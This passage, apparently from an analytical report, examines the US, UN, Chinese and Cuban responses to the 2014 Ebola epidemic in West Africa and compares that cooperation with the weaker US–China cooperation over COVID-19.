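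Frieden and Damon credit the projection with speeding up the American and global response. But the published paper refers to new American commitments, so it probably appeared after Obama's announcement. The Joint Staff study concludes that Frieden's eyewitness reports from West Africa in late August were the deciding factor in sending troops. Officials also used similar forecasts to seek help from other countries. On 18 September, Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, spoke of a "steep, terrifying curve" that governments had to bend.

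### Soldiers and civilians

General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had recommended that troops not treat patients and that they provide only what civilian agencies could not. Troops built treatment units and a 25-bed hospital for infected health workers, ran laboratories, flew supplies and trained medical staff. The force peaked at 2,692 soldiers in Liberia and Senegal, according to NDU Press (2016).

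Civilians did most of the medical and public health work. By July 2015 the CDC had sent more than 1,200 employees to the affected countries, compared with about 300 who had worked on smallpox over more than a decade. They helped each government set up an emergency centre that reported to the country's president and, with partners, trained more than 25,000 health workers. The US Public Health Service treated patients at the hospital the soldiers had built.

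Huang reports that the United States provided $1.76 billion of the $3.62 billion in humanitarian funding for the epidemic in 2014. Total US spending eventually exceeded $2.3 billion. Britain gave $364 million in 2014 and France gave $108 million.

The United States, Britain and France each concentrated on one country, largely following historical ties. The United States took the lead in Liberia, which freed American slaves had helped to found, while Britain focused on Sierra Leone and France on Guinea, their former colonies. Britain promised Sierra Leone hundreds of beds and the staff to run them. The French ambassador to the UN said France's aid would focus on Guinea because France had been asked to help there.

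The three allies coordinated their work but did not divide it strictly. The CDC worked in all three affected countries and ran a laboratory in Bo, Sierra Leone, that had processed more than 20,000 samples by mid-2015. The arrangement gave each affected government one main outside partner. Its weakness was that people carried the virus across borders, so someone also had to manage the response across the region.

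### Resolution 2177 and the UN mission

The UN Security Council took up the epidemic on 18 September. All fifteen members, including the five that can veto resolutions (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), voted for Resolution 2177, which the United States had proposed. The Council declared the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, counted 130 co-sponsors, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, while Scrip's *Ebola* gives 134. Both sources describe the number as a record.

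The Council asked governments to send field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff. It also asked them to lift travel restrictions that isolated the affected countries, and urged airlines to keep flying. None of these requests was binding. Under the UN Charter, the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to peace, but it did neither here.

Russia had annexed Crimea only six months earlier, so general goodwill does not explain its vote. Russia and China had little to lose by supporting the resolution. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had requested international help in a letter of 29 August, so the resolution did not override their governments' wishes. The text blamed no state for the outbreak. Both countries were already sending aid and could use the debate to publicise it. China also had commercial reasons to want the epidemic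 over, since Chinese firms had about $15 billion of work under way in West Africa. Neither delegate gave these as reasons for the vote, so this explanation is an inference. By contrast, the Council took months to agree on a resolution in 2020, when the United States and China were blaming each other for COVID-19.

At the same meeting, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), the UN's first emergency health mission. The General Assembly authorised it the next day. The WHO answers to its own member states, not to the Secretary-General, so Ban could not order it to lead the other agencies. UNMEER was meant to unite the agencies under one strategy.

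Lupel and Snyder find that UNMEER was better at setting direction and raising money than at coordinating work in the field. It was slow to recruit staff, and at first it gave too many orders from the top and failed to involve women's groups and affected communities. Their institute had studied the mission together with Ban's office, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise. Other critics complained that the mission bypassed the UN's existing office for emergency coordination. It closed in July 2015.

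### Projected and actual cases

The epidemic stayed far below the worst-case projection. More than 28,600 people fell ill in the three countries over more than two years, about a twentieth of the 550,000 cases projected for two of them by January 2015. The headline projection did not include deaths, but if half of the 550,000 had died, the toll would have been 275,000, compared with about 11,300 recorded deaths.

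| Place and date | Projected without further action | Projected with action | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 31 October 2014 | About 23,000 | – | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 21 January 2015 | – | 10,000–27,000 | 8,500–24,000 |
| Liberia and Sierra Leone, 20 January 2015 | 550,000, or 1.4 million with unreported cases | – | Under 28,600 reported |

The October figures come from *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015), and the January ranges come from Frieden and Damon. The upper end of each range allows for unreported cases.

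Frieden and Damon emphasise how closely the outcome in Liberia matched the projection that assumed action. The match supports the model's general shape, but it does not show which action worked. They infer from the fall in cases that enough patients were isolated, and do not measure isolation separately. Cases could have fallen in much the same way if people had simply stopped touching the sick and the dead.

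The gap between the worst case and the outcome does not measure the lives saved by the response either. The worst case assumed that Liberians would keep behaving as they had in August, which was unlikely once people were dying in the streets. Other researchers also had trouble interpreting the epidemic at the time. In November 2014, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues reported in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* that different models gave different answers for Liberia.

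### The empty treatment units

The American-built units treated very few patients. Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* (2015), citing the New York Times, reports that nine of the eleven units never had a patient. The separate hospital for health workers treated 42 people, 18 of whom had Ebola, according to AFP (2015). Even if these 18 are added to the 28, the American-built facilities treated only 46 people with Ebola, in a country with at least 8,500 cases.

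Sources disagree about the number of treatment units. Michigan Public (2015) reports that 17 were originally planned but several were never built. The U.S. Army's *Liberia mission brings unique challenges, high rewards for engineer team* (2015) puts the number at ten. Huang credits the United States with 15 units and 1,700 beds, but the bed count seems to describe the original plan, since 17 units of 100 beds would make 1,700. The engineers later cut the design to 50 beds per unit.

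The American units opened too late to treat many people. Demand for beds in Liberia peaked in September, but the units began operating in early November. By then, many hospitals that had been turning patients away had empty beds.

### What turned the epidemic

Treatment units helped, but most of the benefit came before the American ones opened. Washington and Meltzer estimate that admitting patients to units prevented 2,244 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. That is about a seventh of the difference between the 23,000 cases projected for the end of October and the 6,525 reported. The comparison is rough because the projection started from late August, but it suggests that much of the difference had other causes.

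Traditional burials probably helped spread Ebola, because mourners washed and touched the bodies. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* fitted a model to total reported cases and estimated a daily transmission rate of 0.489 at Liberian funerals, three times the rate in the community. Since funerals lasted about two days, this implies roughly one new infection at each traditional funeral of an Ebola victim. In Sierra Leone, the estimated funeral rate was slightly lower than the community rate, so safer burials may have mattered less there. The researchers did not trace infections at funerals.

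People also had less contact with each other. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* simulated the spread through social networks and found that the networks had thinned by about 19 percent by the last months of 2014. The estimated number of people each patient infected fell well below one in Liberia after mid-October, but stayed around 1.9 in Sierra Leone. The model could not separate the effect of official measures from that of people's own caution. Its exact numbers are also doubtful, because it puts Liberia's rate above 2.3 until mid-October, when demand for beds there had already been falling for weeks.

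The measures worked only if communities accepted them. The New York Times reported that residents of the Guinean village of Wabengou blocked the road with a tree and attacked officials' cars because they believed outsiders were bringing the virus. In Liberia and Sierra Leone, CDC staff reduced resistance by working out burial practices that let families mourn in an acceptable way. Many officials concluded that the "inexpensive, nimble measures" residents took did much more than the American treatment centres, according to a New York Times report quoted in KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons*.

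Foreign help was still important. USAID paid for burial teams, first in Liberia and later in Sierra Leone. According to ADF's *Liberia Shares Lessons from Ebola Epidemic*, additional laboratories cut the time for a test from three days to two or three hours, so health workers could separate Ebola patients from people with malaria much sooner. From October, the CDC and its partners sent teams to isolate and treat patients quickly in remote areas. Frieden and Damon say this halved the time needed to control an outbreak and doubled survival, but the comparison is between earlier and later outbreaks, and conditions were improving anyway.

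Cases in Liberia most likely fell because Liberians changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and because existing treatment units and foreign-funded teams isolated more patients. No study separates the effects of these causes well. The evidence is much clearer that the American construction programme, the most visible part of the operation, contributed little to the decline.

### Lateness, militarisation and fear at home

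According to Fox 5 DC's *US-built Ebola treatment centers reportedly sit empty in Liberia*, Moses Massaquoi, a Liberian official, said the American units were "too late" and would not have been too many if they had come when Liberia needed them. The usual reply is that nobody could know in September that cases would soon fall, and that the risk of a catastrophe justified building beds that might stay empty. The units also gave Liberia spare capacity if the virus returned. GBH's *What Should Liberia Do With Its Empty Ebola Treatment Units* (2015) reports that in May 2015 the country was dismantling only 14 of its 21 treatment units.

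This is a good defence of the September decision but a weaker defence of what followed. Michigan Public (2014) reported that in early November the American commander still expected to build all the promised units, though some might be smaller. The six weeks between the ambassadors' declarations and Obama's announcement are even harder to defend. The Joint Staff study argues that careful decision-making in Washington did little harm because Ebola is not highly contagious, but it also says that delayed decisions allowed the disease to spread.

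The operation had benefits beyond the number of patients treated. Rain had made many Liberian roads nearly impassable, and an aviation commander said his aircraft could deliver in two hours what would otherwise have taken weeks. Malac thought the announcement alone changed the mood in Liberia within a day. Her impression cannot be tested, and she had helped to bring the Americans in, but confidence mattered when health workers were too frightened to work.

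The use of soldiers also raised concerns about militarisation, because a military response can frighten people whose trust health workers need. Liberia had seen this in August, when its own security forces tried to quarantine the 50,000 residents of West Point, a slum in Monrovia, and a 16-year-old boy died in the clashes. The Pulitzer Center reports that American troops did not enforce quarantines or police the streets, and MSF itself had called for military help. A stronger complaint is that the troops did too little medical work. They could not treat patients, so in November the WHO was still looking for aid groups to run 14 of the planned units.

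Fear of Ebola also affected the response in the United States. A traveller from Liberia infected two nurses in Dallas and died of the disease. The military put returning troops under controlled monitoring for 21 days, although they had not treated patients, while civilian government staff monitored themselves. The public alarm was excessive but had some basis, because the hospital had at first failed to diagnose the traveller and the CDC had let the second nurse fly when it should have stopped her.

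The CDC responded with a monitoring programme, partly to avoid travel restrictions that would have hampered the work in West Africa. Health departments monitored more than 20,000 people arriving from the three countries. By mid-May 2015 they had sent 28 for medical evaluation, and none had Ebola.

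## China and Cuba in the Ebola response

The United States, Britain and France each concentrated on one of the three countries worst affected by Ebola, but China and Cuba were not part of this arrangement. China competed with the United States, though the two countries traded heavily and their officials met often. Cuba was an old adversary under an American embargo. Both sent medical staff to West Africa when many foreign aid workers were leaving.

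### Chinese aid by round

China began early but on a small scale. In April 2014 it gave supplies worth 1 million yuan, about $163,000, to each of Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea-Bissau, according to Beijing Review (2014). By the end of October, three larger rounds had followed. *China's Aid to Africa's Fight Against Ebola* (Wang, 2018) describes their contents. The largest was the fourth round, worth $82 million, according to Reuters' *China to offer $82 million in fourth round of Ebola aid* (2014).

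| Round | Value | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 4 million yuan ($0.65 million) | Protective suits, disinfectant, monitoring equipment |
| August 2014 | 30 million yuan ($4.9 million) | More than 80 tonnes of supplies by chartered aircraft, and a team of nine experts |
| September 2014 | 200 million yuan ($33 million) | A mobile laboratory and its staff for Sierra Leone, food, cash |
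| October 2014 | 500 million yuan ($82 million) | A treatment unit for Liberia, ambulances, incinerators, training |

These sums add up to 734 million yuan. Chinese officials put the total at about 750 million, so they may have counted some smaller gifts separately. *China's role in the Ebola response* (2014), a brief by the UN Development Programme, valued the four rounds at $123 million. A fifth round, announced in November 2015, was mainly for reconstruction.

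UN records show a much smaller contribution. Huang puts China's total for 2014 at $47 million, 1.3 percent of humanitarian funding for the epidemic and less than Sweden or the Netherlands gave. The gap is partly because the UN figure leaves out medical staff and some equipment, and partly because Chinese aid was slow to arrive. In *U.S.-China Collaboration in Combating the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, a study for the Carter Center, Aboaf found that China had made the seventh-largest pledge by the end of December 2014 but had paid out very little of it. Most goods from the October round travelled by sea and arrived in the first half of 2015, when the epidemic was already shrinking.

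Huang argues that China's contribution looks much better when adjusted for GDP per person, which puts it close to Britain's. This adjustment is too generous, because it favours countries with large populations, and China had the world's second-largest economy to draw on. In *China and Africa's Soft Security*, based partly on fieldwork in the three countries in 2019, Cabestan says Huang overestimates China's role. His description of China as a substantial contributor of goods and staff but a secondary contributor of money fits the figures better.

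According to Huang, China sent 115 infectious disease specialists in August 2014, as aid groups from the United States, Europe and Japan were evacuating their staff. China eventually sent about 1,200 medical workers, including 524 from the People's Liberation Army, the Chinese armed forces. They trained about 13,000 local people, and Wang reports that none of the Chinese staff caught Ebola.

### The laboratory in Sierra Leone and the treatment unit in Liberia

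The mobile laboratory went to Jui, a town near Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. It had safeguards for handling dangerous microbes, and a team of 59 ran both the laboratory and a holding centre for suspected patients. The staff also tested the dead, which showed how many people Ebola had killed and whether families could safely hold traditional burials.

Wang writes that by the end of October the laboratory could test more than 100 samples a day, compared with 70 at the American laboratory and 46 at the British one. Aboaf gives a figure of 40 to 60 tests a day. Wang may be describing the laboratory's capacity and Aboaf its usual output. According to *From Ebola to COVID-19*, an article from IANPHI, an association of national public health institutes, China then built a permanent laboratory at Jui in 87 days, which began testing for Ebola in March 2015.

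The Chinese government has since exaggerated its contribution to the Ebola response. Its white paper *China and Africa in the New Era* (2021), published by China Daily, claims that China was the only country to provide laboratories and set up observation and treatment centres in the affected areas. But Huang counts two Chinese laboratories, twelve American, sixteen Canadian and three British.

China built a 100-bed treatment unit at a stadium in Monrovia, Liberia, for about 120 million yuan (roughly $20 million). Construction took one month, and the unit opened on 25 November 2014 with a military medical team of 163. China supplied the doctors and nurses as well as the building, whereas American troops built treatment units but did not staff them. Like the American units, the Chinese unit opened after demand for beds had peaked. Cabestan reports that by January 2015 it had admitted 61 patients,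 only five of whom had Ebola.

China's military doctors were far more useful in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic lasted longer. They took over a Chinese-built hospital at Jui and converted it for infectious patients within a week. Between October 2014 and March 2015 they treated 285 people with confirmed Ebola, of whom 146 survived. The American-built treatment units in Liberia treated 28. The hospital treated more patients than the new units because it opened sooner and in a country that still needed beds.

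### How the United States approached China

Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, asked the Chinese government for more help while in Beijing to prepare for a meeting between Obama and Xi. Smith dates the visit to September 2014, while Aboaf puts it in August. China had been giving aid since April, so the request may help explain why the aid grew, but not why it began. China announced its third round of aid on 12 September and voted for Resolution 2177 six days later.

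Ryan Hass, the China director on the White House's National Security Council, then suggested that Smith meet Cui Tiankai, the Chinese ambassador in Washington. They spent most of the meeting comparing analyses of the threat and listing what each government was doing. Smith then showed Cui a CDC graph of projected cases rising steeply, and told him that only their two countries were big enough to bend the curve. She wanted mobile laboratories above all, so that people in rural areas could get tested without carrying the virus into crowded cities. Cui said he would speak with his government.

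The White House combined private persuasion with public criticism. In October its press secretary, Josh Earnest, criticised the Chinese and Russian contributions at a briefing, as Walker reported in *White House Takes Shots At China And Russia*. Anonymous American officials were harsher, and one predicted that China would favour Sierra Leone because of its diamonds, according to Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper. On 20 October the World Food Programme's representative in China asked where the country's billionaires were, as Rajagopalan (2014) reported in *China's companies, billionaires must step up to fight Ebola*.

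The fourth round, which Xi announced on 24 October, was worth twice as much as all the earlier aid. Huang believes that criticism made China expand its efforts quickly. The Chinese government must have begun planning such a large package before the World Food Programme spoke, but by then China had been under pressure for weeks. It is therefore impossible to tell how much Smith's meeting with Cui contributed. In the official plan for the round, reproduced in China Daily's *China to provide the 4th batch of assistance to fight ebola* (2014), China did promise to cooperate with the United States, France and Britain on testing, training and information, provided the African governments agreed.

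In November Cui asked to see Smith and Hass privately. He brought a photograph of American military personnel unloading Chinese planes and told them, "We are bending the curve together." Smith remembers the cargo as mobile laboratories, but it was probably materials for China's Ebola treatment unit in Liberia. American troops were based mainly in Liberia, whereas China's mobile laboratory had gone to Sierra Leone in September. In *China's ETU Team, Materials & Equipment Arrive In Liberia*, Liberia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded three Chinese cargo planes landing near Monrovia in late October with materials for the unit. The US Air Force also lent forklifts to unload Chinese supplies in Liberia.

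### How closely Americans and Chinese worked

American and Chinese specialists worked most closely in the laboratory at Jui. Rice (2020), in *Six Crises*, recalls members of both countries' teams working side by side there. Fogarty International Center's *US-China renew commitment to global health security* (2015) reports that Sylvia Burwell, the US health secretary, credited their partnership with saving lives and helping to turn the epidemic around. She said this while thanking a visiting Chinese delegation, so the claim about the epidemic was partly a courtesy. Smith and Aboaf also mention the shared work but do not say how many Americans took part or for how long.

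According to a CDC photograph caption (2015), two Chinese scientists brought the CDC's Ebola test to the new laboratory at Jui, along with supplies and training. As Chinese nationals, they could overcome the language and travel barriers. The American and Chinese disease-control agencies had close ties before the epidemic. Of the Chinese experts who went to West Africa, 24 had graduated from a field epidemiology training programme that the CDC had supported for 15 years.

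The armed forces cooperated much less. Smith says they did not coordinate on the ground, and Huang found no sign that Chinese military doctors worked closely with American or British ones. Cabestan describes limited coordination with the Americans at logistics meetings in Liberia. The Chinese units there dealt daily with UN officials instead. In Guinea, where France led foreign assistance, China did not attend the coordination meetings, although Japan, Russia and Cuba did.

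| Activity | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory at Jui | Staff from both countries worked in the Chinese laboratory | Joint work, on a small scale |
| Airport in Liberia | American personnel and forklifts unloaded Chinese supplies | Coordination |
| Construction in Liberia | Chinese soldiers trained Liberian engineers who then helped the US Army | Coordination at most |
| Treatment units | Each country built its own, on its own timetable | Parallel action |
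| Military medical teams | The two forces attended some of the same meetings | Mainly parallel action |

Countries therefore mostly worked in parallel. This worked well enough for laboratories, because Sierra Leone needed more testing whoever provided it, but less well for treatment units. Aboaf thinks the lack of joint planning probably caused duplication, and the late units in Liberia support this view. With a shared plan, China might have sent the staff and beds to Sierra Leone, where more people were still falling ill. But the three Western allies planned together more closely and still built units that stayed empty, so better coordination with China would not necessarily have prevented this.

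Drug development led to a patent dispute. The American company Mapp Biopharmaceutical had developed an antibody treatment called ZMapp, but producing it in tobacco plants was slow and supplies soon ran out. The Chinese military's medical academy and the company Beijing Mabworks used information in the ZMapp patent to make a similar drug, MIL-77, in mammalian cells. Mabworks quickly produced about 100 doses. Some American officials suspected patent infringement, but the head of Mabworks said the company had a licence.

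MSF gave patients MIL-77 partly because half the patients in the ZMapp trial would not have received ZMapp. Two European nurses who received MIL-77 recovered, but so did many patients without it, and only a controlled trial could have shown whether it worked. In 2015 the companies settled the dispute by agreeing that Mapp could market MIL-77 everywhere except China, after officials had treated a possible medicine as a threat to American property.

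### Why China took part

China had citizens and trade to protect in the region. It accounted for 47 percent of Sierra Leone's trade, 18 percent of Liberia's and 12 percent of Guinea's. Huang reports that as many as 20,000 Chinese nationals lived in the affected countries in the summer of 2014 and that nearly half left during the epidemic. A Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News quotes a Chinese official who put the number living there at several thousand. The Chinese ambassador to Liberia asked companies not to let their workers leave, partly because China wanted to be seen to stay when Westerners fled.

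These interests explain why China cared about West Africa, but they do not explain the size or location of its aid very well. The interests were much the same in April, when China gave 4 million yuan, as in October, when it promised 500 million. Smith thinks Chinese investment was concentrated in Guinea, but Guinea received mostly supplies, while the laboratory went to Sierra Leone and the new treatment unit to Liberia.

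China's memory of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, also influenced its response to Ebola. The government had mishandled the start of the 2002–2003 SARS epidemic, and Smith believes this experience made even senior leaders understand how viruses spread and accept help from any side in stopping them. It also gave China staff who knew how to treat dangerous infections. One of the military hospitals that supplied staff for Sierra Leone had treated SARS patients. In 2014 China was about to host the Youth Olympics and a summit of Pacific leaders, and an imported Ebola case would have been embarrassing. By November Chinese health inspectors had screened more than 26,000 arrivals and found 88 with fevers, none of whom had Ebola.

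Huang acknowledges that the danger to China was low, since it had no direct flights to the three countries. Chinese officials avoided alarming the public, but they described the aid partly as self-protection. Li Bin, the health minister, said that "China by helping West African nations is also helping itself."

Huang and Cabestan both emphasise reputation. Huang sees an effort to win African goodwill and answer complaints that China was interested only in minerals and markets. Cabestan pays more attention to the armed forces, which gained experience of distant operations, epidemic control and medical research. Both explanations are plausible, and reputation also explains why public criticism could influence the Chinese government. But China's precautions at home sometimes damaged its reputation in Africa. It kept athletes from affected countries out of certain events at the Youth Olympics,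 and Sierra Leone and Liberia decided not to send teams.

Aboaf adds that Xi also wanted what he called a new kind of relationship between great powers, and that cooperation on Ebola would help make Obama's November visit to Beijing a success. The timing of the October announcement fits this motive, though the epidemic was also at its worst that autumn. The evidence does not allow a precise ranking of China's motives, but none required it to put American interests above its own, since ending the epidemic would benefit its trade, citizens and reputation.

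### Smith's four lessons

Smith draws four lessons from the negotiations. Governments should keep a health emergency separate from the rest of their relationship, remember that the virus is the adversary, base discussions on facts, and sometimes set aside their talking points. She recalls that Obama and Rice sought China's help because it had the necessary resources, not as part of their China policy.

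The first two lessons describe the officials' private conduct better than the White House's public conduct. Earnest criticised China while Smith was trying to enlist it. That did not prevent cooperation, perhaps because he criticised the size of China's contribution and did not blame China for the epidemic. China did not fully separate health cooperation from the wider relationship either, if Aboaf is right that it hoped to improve that relationship.

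The lesson about facts is sound, but it may depend on existing trust. The graph that Smith showed Cui projected what would happen if nobody did more, and the epidemic stayed far below such projections. A rival who distrusted the CDC could have called the graph an exaggeration. Cui accepted it, which suggests that the two governments already trusted each other's scientists enough to agree on the threat.

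Informality helped because Smith could appeal directly instead of exchanging official statements. But Cui still had to refer the request to Beijing, and China already had its own reasons to agree. Smith's advice is more useful for governments that want to cooperate and need to act quickly than for those that see no benefit in cooperating.

### From the Africa CDC to separate responses in Congo

The contacts continued after the epidemic. In June 2015 the two health ministries renewed an agreement on infectious diseases. In September USAID and the Chinese commerce ministry agreed to coordinate their assistance to African countries and meet every year. Aboaf writes that the second agreement also named the offices responsible for regular communication.

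The most lasting result was support for the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency. In April 2015, the United States signed an agreement with the African Union to help establish the agency, and China signed a similar one in June 2016. Smith dates both to 2016, but Aboaf cites a CDC announcement from April 2015 for the American agreement. Africa CDC began work in 2017, and the review *Politics of disease control in Africa* lists both countries among the agency's funders.

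The separate agreements were parallel action, but the later work involved some coordination. Experts from both the American and Chinese disease-control agencies advised the Africa CDC on monitoring diseases and helped with its training programmes. Each government could support the Africa CDC without placing its own staff under the other's direction.

The 2015 agreements were supposed to make cooperation between the United States and China routine, but it had faded by 2018, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both countries sent experts and money, but Aboaf found no evidence that they worked together. Cabestan reports no coordination even after the WHO declared the outbreak an international emergency in July 2019.

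The disease was the same as in 2014, and both countries had more experience and better formal arrangements. Their worsened political relationship is therefore the most likely reason for the change. But China also had less reason to act in the Congolese outbreak, if Cabestan is right that Chinese assistance there stopped in 2019 because the Congolese government did not ask for it. The change is therefore good evidence that agreements do not sustain cooperation by themselves, but weaker evidence that rivalry alone ended it.

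### Cuba's medical brigade

Cuba sent 165 doctors, nurses and other health workers to Sierra Leone at the beginning of October 2014. Another 91 left for Guinea and Liberia later that month, according to an Associated Press report quoted in KFF's *Cuba's Response To Ebola Outbreak Receives Attention, Praise*. The total was 256, compared with an original offer of 461. Cuba, with 11 million people, sent about one health worker for every 43,000 inhabitants, while China sent fewer than one per million.

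Cuba could respond quickly because medical missions were an established part of its foreign policy. Sifferlin (2014), in *Why Cuba Is So Good at Fighting Ebola*, traces them to an earthquake in Chile around 1960 and reports that more than 50,000 Cuban health workers were serving in 66 countries. Doctors could volunteer for emergencies when they graduated, and they trained for the disease and region before leaving. The missions brought Cuba goodwill, and some countries paid for them. The brigade was useful regardless of these motives, especially as the WHO was desperate for people willing to treat patients.

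The Cubans in West Africa worked under WHO direction, so the United States did not have to negotiate with Cuba over their deployment. But the two governments exchanged information at meetings. In October José Ramón Cabañas, the head of Cuba's diplomatic mission in Washington, attended an Ebola briefing at the State Department, as Weinberg (2014) reported in *Despite Diplomatic Friction, US and Cuba Working Together Against Ebola*. At the briefing, Secretary of State John Kerry praised "a country of just 11 million people" for sending so many health workers. The following week Jeffrey DeLaurentis, Cabañas's American counterpart in Havana, took part in a briefing for foreign ministers.

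A CDC employee's trip to Cuba for a meeting on Ebola also angered Republicans. Fidel Castro, the former president, had written on 17 October that Cubans would "happily cooperate" with American personnel, but said that the purpose was not peace between the two countries. Both governments could therefore welcome the contacts without giving up their wider positions.

These contacts amounted to parallel action with some sharing of information. The United States also worked against Cuban missions through a State Department programme, begun under President George W. Bush, that encouraged Cuban medical workers abroad to apply for asylum at American embassies. *Cuba's Sending Doctors to Fight Ebola in West Africa*, an opinion article in The Nation, calls this an effort to weaken Cuba's medical assistance, but offers no evidence that American diplomats tried to recruit members of the Ebola brigade.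 The programme chiefly targeted Cubans in Venezuela, but it gave Cuba a good reason to distrust American contact with its doctors, even while Kerry was praising them.

The trade embargo also remained in force. Joint work would have raised questions about which supplies and payments American law allowed, although many of them did not arise because of the WHO's role. The State Department said that cooperation on Ebola did not signal a breakthrough on the embargo or other disputes. It cited Cuba's human rights record and the case of Alan Gross, a USAID contractor whom Cuba had held since 2009.

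### Did Ebola help the US–Cuba thaw?

The Ebola epidemic cannot have started the rapprochement between Cuba and the United States, because officials from the two countries began secret talks in June 2013, nine months before the first report of Ebola in Guinea. On 21 October 2014 Agence France-Presse reported that Cuba's work against Ebola was helping to thaw relations. This claim looked convincing when the two governments announced eight weeks later that they would restore diplomatic ties.

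The Ebola response may still have made the final steps easier. Kerry's praise gave Americans a sympathetic image of Cuba shortly before the announcement, and the meetings let diplomats from both countries appear together in public. The talks could also have helped cooperation on Ebola, since officials who knew about them had a reason to encourage friendly contacts and less reason to fear that a meeting about Ebola would damage policy.

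The main obstacles in the negotiations were the fates of Gross and of Cuban agents in American prisons, and nothing suggests that the Ebola briefings helped resolve either. The State Department's denial of a wider breakthrough is weak evidence about Ebola's role, because a spokesperson could not have revealed secret negotiations. The timing of the talks is much stronger evidence, and it indicates that Ebola played at most a minor role.

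### A competitor and an adversary

The United States had far more contact with China than with Cuba, which made closer cooperation possible. American and Chinese disease specialists had trained together for years, and the two armed forces had held their first joint disaster relief exercise in November 2013. Smith could meet an ambassador, and the presidents already had a summit planned. Contact with Cuba was so limited that a diplomat's presence at a public health briefing was news.

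Cuba nevertheless received more praise. The Week's *Ebola response*, a comparison of donations, noted that China faced criticism for its pledge while Cuba won wide approval for its staff. This was a little unfair to China, which later sent far more people, but China's contribution was small for its wealth and Cuba's was remarkably large. The United States also expected China, as a competitor with a large economy, to share the cost. It had not counted on Cuba, so any Cuban help was welcome.

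Both countries preferred to work through international organisations. Cuba put its brigade under the WHO. China answered Rice's request partly by supporting action at the UN, and Aboaf suggests that China may have distrusted a purely American partnership or feared looking as if it and the United States were running the world together. By working through these organisations, both governments could help in a US-led campaign without appearing to follow American orders.

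The outbreak's location also made cooperation easier. Sifferlin notes that Cuba prepared a medical team to help after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the Bush administration declined the offer. Accepting it would have meant relying on an adversary's doctors at home. In 2014 the patients were in West Africa, and the affected governments could accept everyone's help. The United States did not have to let Chinese or Cuban teams into the country, and neither China nor Cuba had to admit failure on its own territory.

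## COVID-19: why the same powers did not act together

The United States and China cooperated against Ebola in 2014 in West Africa, where both were outsiders. COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, and by the end of March 2020 the United States had more recorded cases than any other country. Both governments had far more at stake than in 2014 because their own citizens were dying, yet they cooperated much less.

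### Fewer Americans in Beijing

Some of the contacts that had helped in 2014 were gone before the virus appeared. The United States and China had been fighting a tariff war since 2018. Reuters reported in *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* that the CDC's staff in China had shrunk from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14. The National Science Foundation and USAID also closed their Beijing offices, according to a PoliticusUSA (2020) summary of the same reporting. In *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, Greenberg (2020) checked the CDC's figures and found that total staffing was higher than the Democratic candidate Joe Biden claimed, but that no American staff remained in the jobs most relevant to a new virus.

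Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist, advised the field training programme from inside China's disease-control agency. The programme had trained some of the Chinese experts who went to West Africa. Quick left in July 2019, during the trade dispute, after learning that the US government would end her post that September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*.

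It is hard to know how much these cuts mattered. A resident adviser might have heard early rumours from Wuhan, but local officials there were slow to report cases even to Beijing. And the heads of the two disease-control agencies were in contact within days of the first public notice. The cuts probably did more harm later, when politicians began to quarrel and few Americans were left in Beijing to keep the technical work going.

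### What China shared and what it withheld

Wuhan's health commission published the first notice of the outbreak on 31 December 2019. On 3 January George Gao, the head of China's disease-control agency, discussed it by phone with Robert Redfield, the CDC director. Redfield offered to send American specialists, but the Chinese government did not admit any until February. Meanwhile, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

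China informed the world about COVID-19 sooner than it had about SARS, but a scientist released the most useful information, the virus's genome sequence, without waiting for approval. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the genome by the first days of January, but the government had barred them from publishing such findings without permission. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let a colleague in Australia post his team's sequence online. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for what they called rectification.

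These delays did not immediately damage relations. The two countries signed a trade agreement on 15 January that eased the tariff war, and on 24 January President Donald Trump publicly praised China's "transparency". In early February the State Department helped fly nearly 18 tons of donated medical supplies to China. Later that month two Americans, one from the CDC and one from the National Institutes of Health, joined a joint mission of 25 experts that the WHO and China had organised, but it lasted only nine days. On 27 March, after weeks of mutual accusations, Trump and Xi agreed by telephone to work together, but no common programme followed.

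### Resolution 2532 and the Security Council

The Security Council offers the clearest comparison with 2014, because the same two governments had to agree on a text both times. It adopted Resolution 2177 on Ebola quickly once the affected countries asked for help, but took much longer to adopt Resolution 2532, its first on COVID-19.

| | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First public report | 22 March | 31 December 2019 |
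| WHO declares an international emergency | 8 August | 30 January |
| Appeal to governments | 29 August, by three West African presidents | 23 March, by the UN Secretary-General |
| Resolution | 18 September | 1 July |
| Days from the first report | 180 | 183 |
| Days from the WHO's declaration | 41 | 153 |
| Days from the appeal | 20 | 100 |

Counted from the first report of each epidemic, the UN Security Council took equally long to act on Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020. In 2014, most of that time passed before governments understood how serious the epidemic was. In 2020, they knew by March, but the Council did not reach agreement and vote until 111 days after the WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic (UN, 2020).

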